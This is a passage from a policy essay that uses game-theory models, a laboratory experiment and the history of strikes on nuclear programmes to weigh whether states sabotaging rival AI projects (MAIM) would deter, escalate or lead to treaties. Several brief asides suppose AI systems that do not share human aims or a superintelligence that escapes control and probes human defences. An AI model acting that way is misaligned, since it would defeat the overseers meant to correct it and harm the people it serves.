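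The fraction is θ/(θ + 1), which is always less than one because costs rise faster than the intervention. Heyen and colleagues say the clash has a limit only because of this feature of the cost function. The limit can still be high. If *c* halves in the example, A cools by 4.09 °C and B warms by 2.31 °C, and their payoffs fall to −5.22 and −1.67. Cheaper technology therefore leaves both states worse off, and B would now have been better off if nobody had intervened.

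Stronger disagreement has a similar effect. If Δ doubles to 1.6 and costs stay the same, A cools by 4 °C and B warms by 2.4 °C. Together they spend 10.88, up from 3.2, and the total change is still −1.6 °C. As long as cooling and warming cost the same, the temperature in a clash does not depend on Δ, so someone who measured only the temperature could not tell that spending had more than tripled.

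The model leaves out several things that could matter, such as harm to health from sulphur particles and the possibility that one state's intervention makes the other's more expensive. Heyen and colleagues expect that including side effects would probably strengthen their results, because each state would then do further harm to the other. The model also assumes that both states calculate correctly, which is hard for governments to do during a conflict.

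### A laboratory test

People did considerably worse than theory predicted. Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, had 144 students at the University of Bologna play a similar game for money. Each pair of students had to agree on a decision. The instructions never mentioned the climate, only "production".

In the main part of the experiment, six pairs played together for 15 rounds. Each pair received 150 tokens a round and could produce up to 15 units, at a cost of 4 tokens each. Two pairs wanted the group's total production to be 2, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. A pair lost 10 tokens for every unit by which the total missed its target. If *g* is a pair's own production, *G* the total and *G*\* the pair's target, it earned

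150 − 4|*g*| − 10|*G* − *G*\*|.

In half the groups, pairs could also produce negative amounts, down to −15, at the same cost. This was the equivalent of counter-geoengineering.

In this game, each unit costs a pair 4 tokens, however many it has already produced, and moving the total one unit closer to the pair's target is worth 10. So nothing slows the escalation until a pair reaches the maximum. Theory predicts that the two pairs with the highest targets will each produce 15, the two with the lowest will each produce −15, and the middle pairs will produce 6 between them. A total of 6 is the best result for the group, but reaching it this way takes 66 units, 60 of which cancel out.

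| | Without counteraction | With counteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Average total production | 9.8 | 5.97 |
| Predicted group earnings, as a share of the best possible | 87% | 67% |
| Actual group earnings, as a share of the best possible | 82% | 34% |
| Average earnings of pairs that wanted 2 | 70 | 33 |
| Average earnings of pairs that wanted 6 | 109 | 67 |
| Average earnings of pairs that wanted 10 | 115 | 23 |

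Without counteraction, the pairs that wanted the most production accounted for 86 per cent of it and got roughly the total they wanted, as the free-driver theory predicts. Counteraction brought the average total down to almost exactly the best level, but everyone earned less. The pairs with the lowest target had the most reason to want counteraction, yet they lost more than half their earnings. The middle pairs should have gained from it but also earned less.

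The average total was misleading because totals varied widely. Groups produced exactly 6 in only 4.4 per cent of rounds. The total was zero or less in about 23 per cent of rounds and 15 or more in about 16 per cent. These swings cost the groups 44 per cent of the best possible earnings. Wasted effort cost them 22 per cent, although players worked against each other less strongly than predicted.

Abatayo and colleagues think the two findings are connected. Some pairs seem to have held back from extreme choices in the hope of preventing escalation, and the others could not tell by how much. Suppose the pairs with the highest target produce 15 each, expecting −15 from the pairs with the lowest target, who instead choose −8. If the middle pairs still produce 6, the total jumps to 20 and the group's earnings for that round fall below zero. The swings shrank as players gained experience but never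 disappeared.

Each pair had also played ten rounds against a single other pair. In those games the swings did much less damage than in the larger groups, costing 8 per cent with counteraction, and wasted effort did more. A contest between the United States and China might look more like the two-pair game. If Russia and others were also sabotaging projects, the six-pair game would be a better guide, and the main danger would be that nobody could predict the combined effect of so many states' actions.

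This is the only experimental evidence on counter-geoengineering considered here, and it is limited. Only six large groups played each version, and players earned about 20 euros on average. Pairs could not talk to one another or make agreements, which Abatayo and colleagues think might have helped. But they could see what everyone had done after each round, and most still failed, in 15 chances, to discover that they would earn more by holding back if the others did the same.

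### Why sabotage may not level off

Heyen and colleagues do not discuss AI, so applying the clash model to it is an inference. The two kinds of conflict differ later on, but they would probably begin in the same way. B starts to warm the planet because producing a little warming costs almost nothing, and a state that wants to slow a rival's AI project can begin with a cheap cyber operation that nobody is likely to trace.

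In the climate model, a state escalates by adding more cooling or more warming. It can always add slightly more, until it gradually finds that more is not worth the money. MAIM's escalation ladder instead moves through different kinds of action, from spying to open war. If a developer repairs its network and shuts the hackers out, the saboteur may have no option between giving up and bombing a building.

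An attack can also provoke a bigger one. In the climate example, the tenth response is less than 1 per cent of the size of the first step. If two governments instead made each response 20 per cent bigger than the last attack, the tenth would be about six times the size of the first step. Nobody knows what the ratio of each response to the last attack would be for AI, and it would surely change as the conflict went on, but there is no general reason for it to stay below one. A government that has just lost a data centre may care more about its reputation for toughness than about the consequences of the next attack.

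Retaliation is also hard to confine to AI. In the model, A can respond to warming only with more cooling. A state whose AI project had been attacked could hit the saboteur's data centres, impose sanctions, damage a power grid or use its armed forces elsewhere. It would tend to choose whatever hurt its rival most. If the saboteur had no AI project worth attacking, as might be true of Russia, the victim would have to retaliate against something else.

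In the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Karl Mueller of RAND describes three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects: protect the projects, threaten retaliation, and give rivals reasons not to attack. A large missile strike would leave little doubt about who was responsible, but a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination might remain secret. The victim would then not know whom to punish, so threatening retaliation might not deter such attacks.

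MAIM does not need attribution, and secrecy may help to keep a conflict small, because a government that has not publicly blamed anyone is under less pressure to respond. But once a state expects secret attacks, it may suspect its rival whenever a training run fails, and retaliate for an ordinary fault or for sabotage by a third country.

A strong, believable threat of retaliation from A might prevent the conflict from starting. But it would do so by protecting A's project, and MAIM depends on A believing that B will attack. Mutual sabotage therefore requires retaliation weak enough for the first attack to be worthwhile, and weak retaliation also does less to discourage the second and third attacks.

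Fear of war, above all nuclear war, is the most plausible upper limit on escalation. Wildeford and Delaney set out one line of reasoning in which this fear leads the United States to accept a slowdown. James Fearon's contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues suggests that the fear would persist after AGI arrives. He doubts that AGI would let a state destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons at once. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and keep important systems off any network. If he is right, nobody could safely invade a well-prepared nuclear-armed state, even one that had fallen far behind in AI.

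Fearon's argument would limit a conflict over AI and remove much of the reason for having one, since the losing side would have less to fear, but only if leaders believed it. Fear of nuclear war also works differently from rising costs, which discourage a state a little more with each step. The fear may have little effect early in an escalation and then become overwhelming. Two governments could therefore escalate a long way before discovering that they disagreed about where it became too dangerous.

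### Striking before the other side does

In the climate model, neither side gains a lasting advantage by acting first. The particles fall out of the air and aircraft have to fly again to replace them, so both states can reconsider. But an early attack on an AI project might delay the victim by months and leave it facing a rival whose project was still intact.

This can lead to an attack that neither side wants. Both states have AI projects, and both would prefer peace. The following payoffs are invented, and A's comes first in each cell.

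| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| A strikes | −1, −4 | −2, −2 |

If A is sure that B will wait, A waits too. But suppose A thinks B will strike with probability *p*. Waiting gives A an expected payoff of −4*p*. Striking gives it −1 if B waits and −2 if B strikes, which averages out at −(1 + *p*). A does better to strike when

4*p* > 1 + *p*,

or in other words when *p* is above one-third. At 40 per cent, A attacks a rival that it believes will probably leave it alone. B can work this out. If B learns that A's estimate has reached 40 per cent, B should expect an attack and strike first, even if it had no such plans the day before.

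Preparing for MAIM could raise these estimates, because each state has to take the same steps to make its threat believable as it would if it were about to attack. It has to find its rival's data centres, work out how to damage them and perhaps plant malicious software in advance.

Leaders' beliefs about AI matter here as much as its actual capabilities. Mueller argues that a state might launch a preventive attack because it feared its rival would soon be able to disarm it, even if that was technically impossible. Miles Brundage, another contributor, similarly warns of an "imperative to strike first". Sarah Kreps attributes more of the danger to a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and suggests a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage disagrees, because haste leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. In the payoffs above, openness would help by lowering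 *p*, but speed would leave each side less time to check whether its fears were justified.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race to AGI, beginning with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Economic growth would be highest if both cooperated, but in the dominant equilibrium they sabotage each other. Root then adds repeated play, weapons based on AGI breakthroughs and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish a betrayal later. It may help less when one side could win the whole contest before the next round.

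Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude more hopefully that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Root's last version of the game suggests how both results could be possible. It includes dangers that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse or AI systems that do not share human aims, and these could make cooperation worthwhile. A state's best policy therefore depends heavily on how much it fears a shared disaster, and no model can determine that.

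### What players do in exercises

Tabletop exercises give some idea of how people might behave under this kind of pressure. In the games MIRI described, the American and Chinese teams mostly kept their sabotage secret and carried on with their own projects. Players have gone further in Intelligence Rising, where teams play governments and AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that, in the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

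A series of exercises at RAND supports Mueller's point about beliefs. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) asked participants how the United States government should respond to the development of an AGI. The answers depended on how much time participants thought they had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who thought it would give the first state to build it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. That is worrying because a government also uses those procedures to find out that its information is wrong.

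A tabletop game can show that informed people, given a certain role and certain facts, find a course of action reasonable. It can also turn up moves that the designers had not thought of. But it cannot show how likely a war is. Games are not a fair sample of real crises, because the designers choose the scenario, the facilitators judge the results of each move and the players' mistakes have no real consequences. Even if the games were a fair sample, and teams used force in four out of 12, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 65 per cent.

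War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* distinguishes teaching and exploratory games from what it calls analytic wargames, which are built like experiments, with controlled conditions, a definite hypothesis and enough runs for a statistical result. The Bologna study comes close to this, since the ability to counteract was the only planned difference between its two versions. But its students were choosing numbers on a screen and had no reason to think about missiles. An analytic game about MAIM might give experienced officials the same AI crisis many times and change only one thing, such as whether the two sides had agreed on an escalation ladder beforehand.

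### Does MAIM make escalation more likely?

Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all writing for RAND, think sabotaging AI projects would escalate. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their main objections. They doubt that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also doubt that either would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious moment to attack. And a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it, so the threat gives each side a reason to hurry.

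They worry most about the effect on a crisis, and warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other's progress with an intensity they call close to paranoia, and would have to decide on poor evidence whether the critical moment had come.

The first and last of these objections are in some tension. If neither state can do serious damage without nuclear weapons, neither has much reason to fear a sudden attack. The first objection may also be overstated, because the most advanced computing is concentrated in far fewer than hundreds of places. But even a weak threat can be dangerous, because a government might wrongly believe that a limited strike would be enough, or its rival might wrongly believe that a strike was coming. In the payoffs above, *p* is what A believes about B, and that belief can start a war even if it is wrong.

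Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as they do about poor visibility, that the danger comes with any race to superintelligence. They say escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. They also reject the charge by Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the coercive one and its rivals are defending themselves. They expect this view to become normal as governments grasp the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

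A fair test of MAIM does have to compare it with the race that would otherwise take place. The self-defence argument gives less reason to think MAIM would be stable, because even if B has every right to attack, A's government is likely to regard an attack on its territory as aggression and to respond accordingly.

More practically, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an agreed escalation ladder would reduce the danger, because a rival could then recognise mild interference as a warning. This would address one problem in the Bologna experiment, that players could not tell how far the others would go. With the payoffs above, both sides would wait if talks lowered each side's estimate of the chance of an attack from 40 to 20 per cent.

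But even with a ladder, striking still becomes worthwhile at one-third, so another scare would put the two governments back where they started. Clear rules might also make the lower rungs seem safe and so encourage states to use them more often. A warning attack also shows the victim that its rival is willing and able to attack, which gives the victim a reason to raise its estimate of *p*.

Making projects harder to destroy would change the threshold itself. Suppose each state could recover well enough from a surprise attack that its loss from waiting and being struck fell from 4 to 2.5. Striking would then be the better choice only if *p* were above two-thirds. Mazarr recommends this kind of resilience, along with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by building the first strike into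 the system. Frelinger and Mueller also prioritize resilience over winning the race or slowing it down.

Mazarr is confident partly because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one state gains complete control. Progress still seems likely to be uneven, but the acceleration of early 2026 makes it less certain to be gradual. If progress were rapid, states would have less time to become resilient and more reason to panic.

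Resilience also conflicts with MAIM's aim of keeping data centres vulnerable, since rivals cannot block a project that can survive their attacks. But that vulnerability makes it risky to wait while a rival may be preparing to strike. Mazarr's version of resilience includes hiding and dispersing parts of a country's AI infrastructure. This would make a surprise attack less rewarding, but a rival that discovered the hidden sites might well conclude that the race had entered its last stage.

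## Irreversibility and decisive advantage

Hidden and dispersed sites would help an AI project survive an attack, but part of the project would probably survive without them, because its owner can copy a trained model's files and its engineers remember how they made it. A cooling programme leaves much less behind, because the cooling wears off.

### What remains after a project stops

Sulphur particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two. Suppose they last a year on average and fall out at a rate proportional to the amount left. If A grounds its aircraft, 37 per cent of the layer is left after one year and 14 per cent after two. To keep the layer at full strength, A has to release as much sulphur every year as the whole layer contains, for as long as it wants the cooling to last. B can therefore still counteract the cooling in the tenth year or the thirtieth.

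Ending the programme that late would harm B along with everyone else. If A had hidden a degree of greenhouse warming for several decades, most of that warming would return within a few years of the last flight, an effect climate scientists call termination shock. B's threat is therefore easier to believe early in a programme than late.

An attack on an AI project would do more lasting damage. B could destroy chips and buildings that A would need months or years to replace. But B would also have to find every copy of A's latest model, since A could resume from any one of them. The Amazon customers who permanently lost data in the Iranian strikes had stored it in only one place, but a government that expected sabotage would presumably keep copies in several.

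Covert sabotage might do more lasting damage to the model. If B corrupted a training run and nobody noticed for months, A's backups would contain the same fault. But A would still have its methods and could probably train a replacement faster than it trained the original. As AI systems take over more of the research, more of the skill involved will also be in files that A can copy.

Success would also be harder to reverse if superintelligence gave A a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist.

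### How much time attacks on nuclear programmes bought

There is no public record of a state using force to stop a superintelligence project, so the best evidence on delay comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. The most disputed case is Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq that eight Israeli aircraft destroyed on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq's programme by up to 15 years. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that the raid caused no substantial delay and may even have sped up the programme.

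Reiter's case depends on what Iraq could have done with an intact reactor. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. The CIA estimated the reactor's yearly output at 1 kilogram and Israel estimated it at 8, so Iraq would have needed between about eight months and five years to make enough for one bomb. French technicians were always at the site, and diverting that much plutonium would have meant moving radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Reiter thinks the technicians would have noticed and France would have cut off the fuel.

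Saddam Hussein responded to the raid by committing to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, and by 1987 Iraq had begun turning nuclear material into a weapon, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. The institute cites the political scientist Scott Silverstone's "preventive war paradox", in which an attack succeeds as a military operation but makes the attacker less safe in the long run. Iraq also hid, dispersed and fortified its new facilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that 43 days of bombing in the 1991 Gulf War failed to destroy the programme, which ended only when United Nations teams destroyed the equipment on the ground.

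Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* finds that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Reiter puts the start earlier, in December 1979, when Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. Barak's estimate looks too high on either account. Iraq was close to a bomb by 1991, so the raid can hardly have delayed it by much more than ten years, and even a ten-year delay would mean that Iraq had been about to get a bomb in 1981.

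Even a short delay can matter a lot if something else stops the project in the meantime. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argued that Israel's 1981 raid kept Iraq from having a bomb in time for the Gulf War, and that Iraq's defeat then ended its chances of getting one. This is a reasonable defence of the raid's results, but Israel could not have planned on that war when it attacked.

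There is less evidence about sabotage by software. Stuxnet probably affected 11 per cent of Iran's vulnerable centrifuges. If it cut production by the same share for a year, Iran lost about six weeks' output. The real loss may have been larger, because engineers also had to work out why the machines were breaking. But Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent purity, just short of weapons grade.

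### The strikes on Iran

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged its three known working enrichment plants. Within days, Americans were arguing over how far the bombing had set back Iran's nuclear program. NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) reported an initial estimate of "a few months", which the White House press secretary called "flat-out wrong".

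American intelligence agencies later estimated a somewhat longer delay of roughly six months. Before the strikes, they thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. The estimate was the same in May 2026, after two months of a new war that President Trump had launched partly to stop Iran from getting a bomb. American forces had concentrated on conventional targets this time, and some analysts also thought that few of the remaining major nuclear sites would be easy and safe to destroy.

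These estimates measure how long Iran would take to build a bomb if it tried, not when it will have one. Since the figure had not fallen in almost a year, Iran had probably rebuilt little, and the practical delay may be longer than six months. The estimates may also miss some of the damage. Israel has killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. The former UN inspector David Albright told Reuters that know-how can be destroyed even though "knowledge can't be bombed," and he thinks the killings have made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

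Iran's enriched uranium survived the strikes better than the rest of its nuclear programme, and it was also the easiest part to move. Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. One detailed assessment put 265 to 287 kilograms under the rubble at Isfahan, and American agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach it through a narrow opening. A trained AI model would be even easier to save, because its owner could send a copy abroad.

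The strikes also made the programme harder to monitor. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential November 2026 report in which the agency admitted it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in 2025.

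Iran has started some rebuilding. In July 2026, satellite images showed repairs at Parchin and the deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain site, but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*). By September, analysts saw a surge of construction at Pickaxe Mountain (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran's Pickaxe Mountain sees construction surge as US weighs underground strikes*). Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested that Iran's case for building a bomb might be growing. Iran still denies wanting one, so it is too early to say whether it will follow Iraq's example.

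### When attacks work

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) draws on a dataset of all attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941. Israel succeeded against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 because each had concentrated its facilities in one place. Attacks also helped when they scared off foreign suppliers, as when France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the 1981 Osirak raid. Coalition bombing of Iraq did worse in 1991 because the coalition didn't know where all the facilities were. Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that strikes on Iran would work, and their doubts have held up fairly well. Their reasons were that Iran's programme was spread out, probably included secret sites and had enough skilled people to rebuild.

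How a state responds to an attack may also depend on how far its programme has advanced. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state at an early stage may decide that rebuilding is not worth the cost. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster. It has also invested a lot of money, and powerful people at home have a stake in the work, so an attack may make it more determined. There are so few cases that this is little more than a plausible hypothesis.

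AI projects resemble the easier targets in some ways. The most advanced computing is concentrated in a few places, and developers depend on a small number of chip suppliers. But the United States and China both have many skilled people and have invested heavily, so Braut-Hegghammer would expect them to rebuild. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states have rarely attacked a nuclear programme without a history of violent conflict with its owner, and that most attacks came during wars.

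A six-month delay could matter more in AI than it has in Iran. If B were three months behind A and delayed A by six months, B would be three months ahead. Such a delay would be very useful to a state that wants to win the race, but less useful to one that wants nobody to build superintelligence, because A would still have its methods and a strong reason to catch up.

### How reliable sabotage has to be

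A state that expects sabotage still has to decide whether the attempt is worth making. Suppose that finishing the project is worth *W* to A, that A loses *L* if B sabotages it, and that not building is worth 0. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, building gives A an average payoff of

(1 − *s*)*W* − *sL*.

A does better to abstain only if this is below zero, which means

*s* > *W*/(*W* + *L*).

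| Value of success | Sabotage must succeed with a probability above | Failures B can afford |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = *L* | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| *W* = 9*L* | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| *W* = 99*L* | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |

This applies ordinary expected-value arithmetic to MAIM. Nobody knows the values of *W* and *L* for superintelligence, and the calculation ignores caution, which would make A easier to deter.

Sabotage involves several steps, and each can fail. If B has a 90 per cent chance of detecting the project in time and a 90 per cent chance of then disabling it, *s* is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. That would deter A only if success were worth less than about 4.3 times the loss. If A also saw a 10 per cent chance that B would decide not to act, *s* would fall to 0.73 and the limit to 2.7 times the loss. To raise *s* from 0.81 to 0.99, B would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of success at both detection and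 disabling. The strikes on Iran suggest that such reliability is unlikely, since they wrecked the known plants but left the uranium unaccounted for.

B could instead raise *L* by threatening targets outside the project. If *W* is 99 and *L* rises from 1 to 10, the required probability falls from 0.99 to about 0.91. But B would then rely partly on punishment, which makes a wider conflict more likely.

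Deterrence is harder still if part of a project survives an attack, because A then has less to lose by trying again. Suppose that success is worth 3 to A, sabotage is worth −1 and the probability of sabotage, *s*, is 0.81. A single attempt is worth −0.24 on average, so A abstains. Now suppose that A would keep its models and methods after an attack, so that a second failure would be worth only −0.25. A second attempt would then be worth 0.37 on average. The option to make it raises the value of the first attempt to about 0.06, so A builds.

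There is less to gain in the climate case, and on the AI Impacts estimates a success rate of about nine in ten would be enough. The gain is also limited, since a state in Heyen and colleagues' model can do no better than get its preferred temperature at no cost. In the example where A wants 2.8 °C of cooling, that outcome would be worth 7.84 more to A than an untouched climate, and cooling unopposed would be worth 5.23 more.

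A limited prize does not guarantee deterrence, because in the same example A would cool the climate even if it knew that B would counteract the cooling. But neither state can win everything, so both can accept losing a round. A state that expects superintelligence to settle the contest permanently may think that it cannot accept a loss.

### If giving up costs as much as losing

The threshold assumes that A loses nothing by abstaining. If Rehman and colleagues are right that halting a project costs about as much as losing it to sabotage, abstaining is worth −*L* instead of 0, and A does better to build whenever

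(1 − *s*)*W* − *sL* > −*L*, or (1 − *s*)(*W* + *L*) > 0.

This is true whenever *s* is below 1. Even sabotage that worked 999 times in 1,000 would not deter A, because A would have nothing more to lose by trying.

The objection is weaker if A would lose more from an attack than from giving up. If A loses *H* by halting, the threshold becomes (*W* + *H*)/(*W* + *L*). With *W* = 9 and *L* = 1, it is 0.9 when *H* is 0, 0.95 when *H* is 0.5 and 1 when *H* is 1. A missile strike would probably push *L* well above *H*, because A would lose buildings and chips that it could have used for something else. Covert sabotage that only spoils a training run would leave A hardly worse off than if it had stopped the run itself. The objection is therefore strongest against the mild sabotage that a cautious state would try first.

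In terms of the formula, the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja that the threat can steer a rival away from an intelligence recursion gives A a third option. Suppose that slower development, with people still in charge of the research, is worth *V* to A and that B would leave it alone. A then avoids the recursion if

*s* > (*W* − *V*)/(*W* + *L*).

With *W* = 9, *L* = 1 and *V* = 3, the threshold falls to 0.6, so an 81 per cent success rate is enough for the saboteur. This is a strong answer to Rehman and colleagues, because A can comply without giving up its programme. It requires B to tell the two methods apart and A to trust that B will tolerate the slower one. It would also fail if the slower method led to the same decisive advantage, because B would then have to threaten that method too.

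Hendrycks and Khoja expect a determined rival to spend heavily on protection. This would slow A down, but it would also make sabotage less likely to succeed. With the same values of *W* and *L*, cutting *s* from 0.81 to 0.4 raises A's average payoff from 0.9 to 5, so A would gain from any protection that achieved this cut and cost less than 4.1. The threat of sabotage might therefore produce a project that starts later and is much harder to stop.

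### Would the winner take everything?

The size of *W* depends largely on whether superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals through means such as better drones or cyberweapons, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A "strategic monopoly" would remove those deterrents too and leave rivals at the winner's mercy. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence could lead to either, because it would speed up all military research, not just produce one new weapon.

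The case for expecting a monopoly starts with an intelligence recursion, which could turn a lead that hardly matters today into an enormous one. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". Suppose that A starts a recursion three months before B and its research becomes ten times as fast. By the time B starts, A has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. If A instead does a decade's worth of research every month, it has made 30 years of progress.

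Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such a gap would open. They say AI might keep improving without a sudden jump, as it had since 2022, and they put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025. They also think China could steal American models and protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. But theft would be less useful during a recursion. If research ran at ten times its old speed, a model stolen a month ago would be as outdated as one stolen ten months ago at the old speed.

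The gaps were still small in late 2026. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* had found a longer lag in cybersecurity. These figures support Wildeford and Delaney, but they cover only released models, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones.

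A three-month gap also matters more when progress is faster. By METR's figures, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell as much in three months of 2026 as it would have in about 21 months at the earlier rate. Followers have kept up so far, so faster progress does not necessarily leave them behind. But their success in 2026 is weak evidence about a recursion, in which A's research might speed up well before B's.

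Military power would lag behind faster research, because factories have to build new weapons and armed forces have to test them and learn to use them. A superintelligence might shorten these steps, particularly for cyberweapons, which need no factory. But the United States could not dictate to the Soviet Union even from 1945 to 1949, when it had the world's only nuclear weapons. A strategic monopoly still seems much harder to achieve than a large lead in research, because A would have to be confident of disabling nearly all of B's nuclear weapons.

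Governments might act on the fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, even if that fear were wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and neither the Soviet Union nor China went on to dominate the world.

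This dispute creates a problem for MAIM. If superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, B has a strong reason to attack, but A also has so much to gain that even a small chance of success looks worthwhile. If it would bring only a modest lead, A is easier to deter, but B would hardly risk a war to prevent it. Deterrence works best if B fears domination and A expects to gain much less than B thinks A will.

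Fear of losing control of the system helps more, because it gives B a reason to attack and also lowers the value A expects from success. Suppose success is worth 9 to A if it keeps control and −9 if it does not, and A sees a one-in-three chance of losing control. *W* then falls from 9 to 3. With *L* = 1, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.75, so sabotage that works 81 per cent of the time would deter A.

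### Riding out the race

A state could also try to make a rival's success less dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller propose this in AGI Rideout, a strategy they published at RAND in April 2026. They recommend that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop counters to new AI-enabled weapons as rivals produce them. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster whichever way the race goes, and to keep as many options as possible open for American leaders afterwards. They don't want to slow AI progress, and their strategy doesn't depend on the United States finishing first.

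Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Missile submarines are a familiar example. Neither superpower could expect to destroy the other's submarines in a surprise attack, so neither had to launch its missiles at the first warning. An AI equivalent would let a state fall behind for a while without expecting to lose everything.

In the deterrence formula, countermeasures reduce *W*. If B could defend against most of the weapons that A's superintelligence might design, success might be worth 9*L* to A instead of 99*L*, and the required reliability of sabotage would fall from 0.99 to 0.9. B would also lose less by waiting, so it would need stronger evidence before it attacked. B might decide that it no longer needed to threaten sabotage.

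Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives another reason why arriving first may not decide the contest. He expects the winner to collect its benefits over many years and to lose some of them to accidents, misuse and disruption. A more careful follower could therefore win in the long run. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader gains 10 a year from advanced AI but loses 6 to such problems, while a follower starts two years later, also gains 10 a year and loses only 3. The follower's total would overtake the leader's about four years and eight months after the leader started.

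Jackson's argument covers futures between extreme abundance and catastrophe. It assumes that the leader leaves the follower free to catch up, but a state with a strategic monopoly might not. It is also doubtful that resilience would protect people from a superintelligence that nobody controls, since it could keep looking for weaknesses in their defences.

If only the United States adopted rideout, its hardened projects might also persuade China that its last chance to intervene was disappearing. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that "an opaque, heavily hardened race" would invite panic. The danger would be smaller if the United States put more effort into protecting power grids, hospitals and nuclear command systems than into fortifying its most advanced data centres. Protecting civilian services and nuclear command would make an American defeat less likely without making an American bid for dominance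 much harder to stop.

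## Whether the threat leads to a negotiated settlement

State B could also use its threat to bargain. If A expects counteraction to spoil its project, it may prefer a deal that gives it part of what it wants. Heyen and colleagues add a round of treaty-making to their climate model and find that the threat makes A more willing to sign, but the treaty can leave the two states worse off in total than if B had been unable to counteract.

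### Two kinds of treaty

In the extended model, A and B can sign a treaty before either intervenes in the climate. A deployment treaty commits them to the amount of cooling that maximises their combined payoff, while a moratorium treaty commits them not to cool or warm at all. Each treaty needs both signatures, and a state signs only if it expects to do better than it would without a treaty. If they sign nothing, they choose their interventions simultaneously, as before.

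The threat matters because, once the two disagree enough, A can expect a climate clash instead of unopposed cooling if they sign nothing.

Under the deployment treaty, each state changes the temperature by

2θ/(4θ + 1) × *T̄*.

Sharing the work saves money because costs rise with the square of the intervention. Two states that each cool by 1 °C pay half as much in total as one state that cools by 2 °C. With the values from the earlier example (*b* = 2, *c* = 1, *T̄* = −2), each state cools by 0.89 °C. The total of 1.78 °C is the same however much they disagree, but their disagreement, Δ, determines whether they sign. The formulas in the paper give these results:

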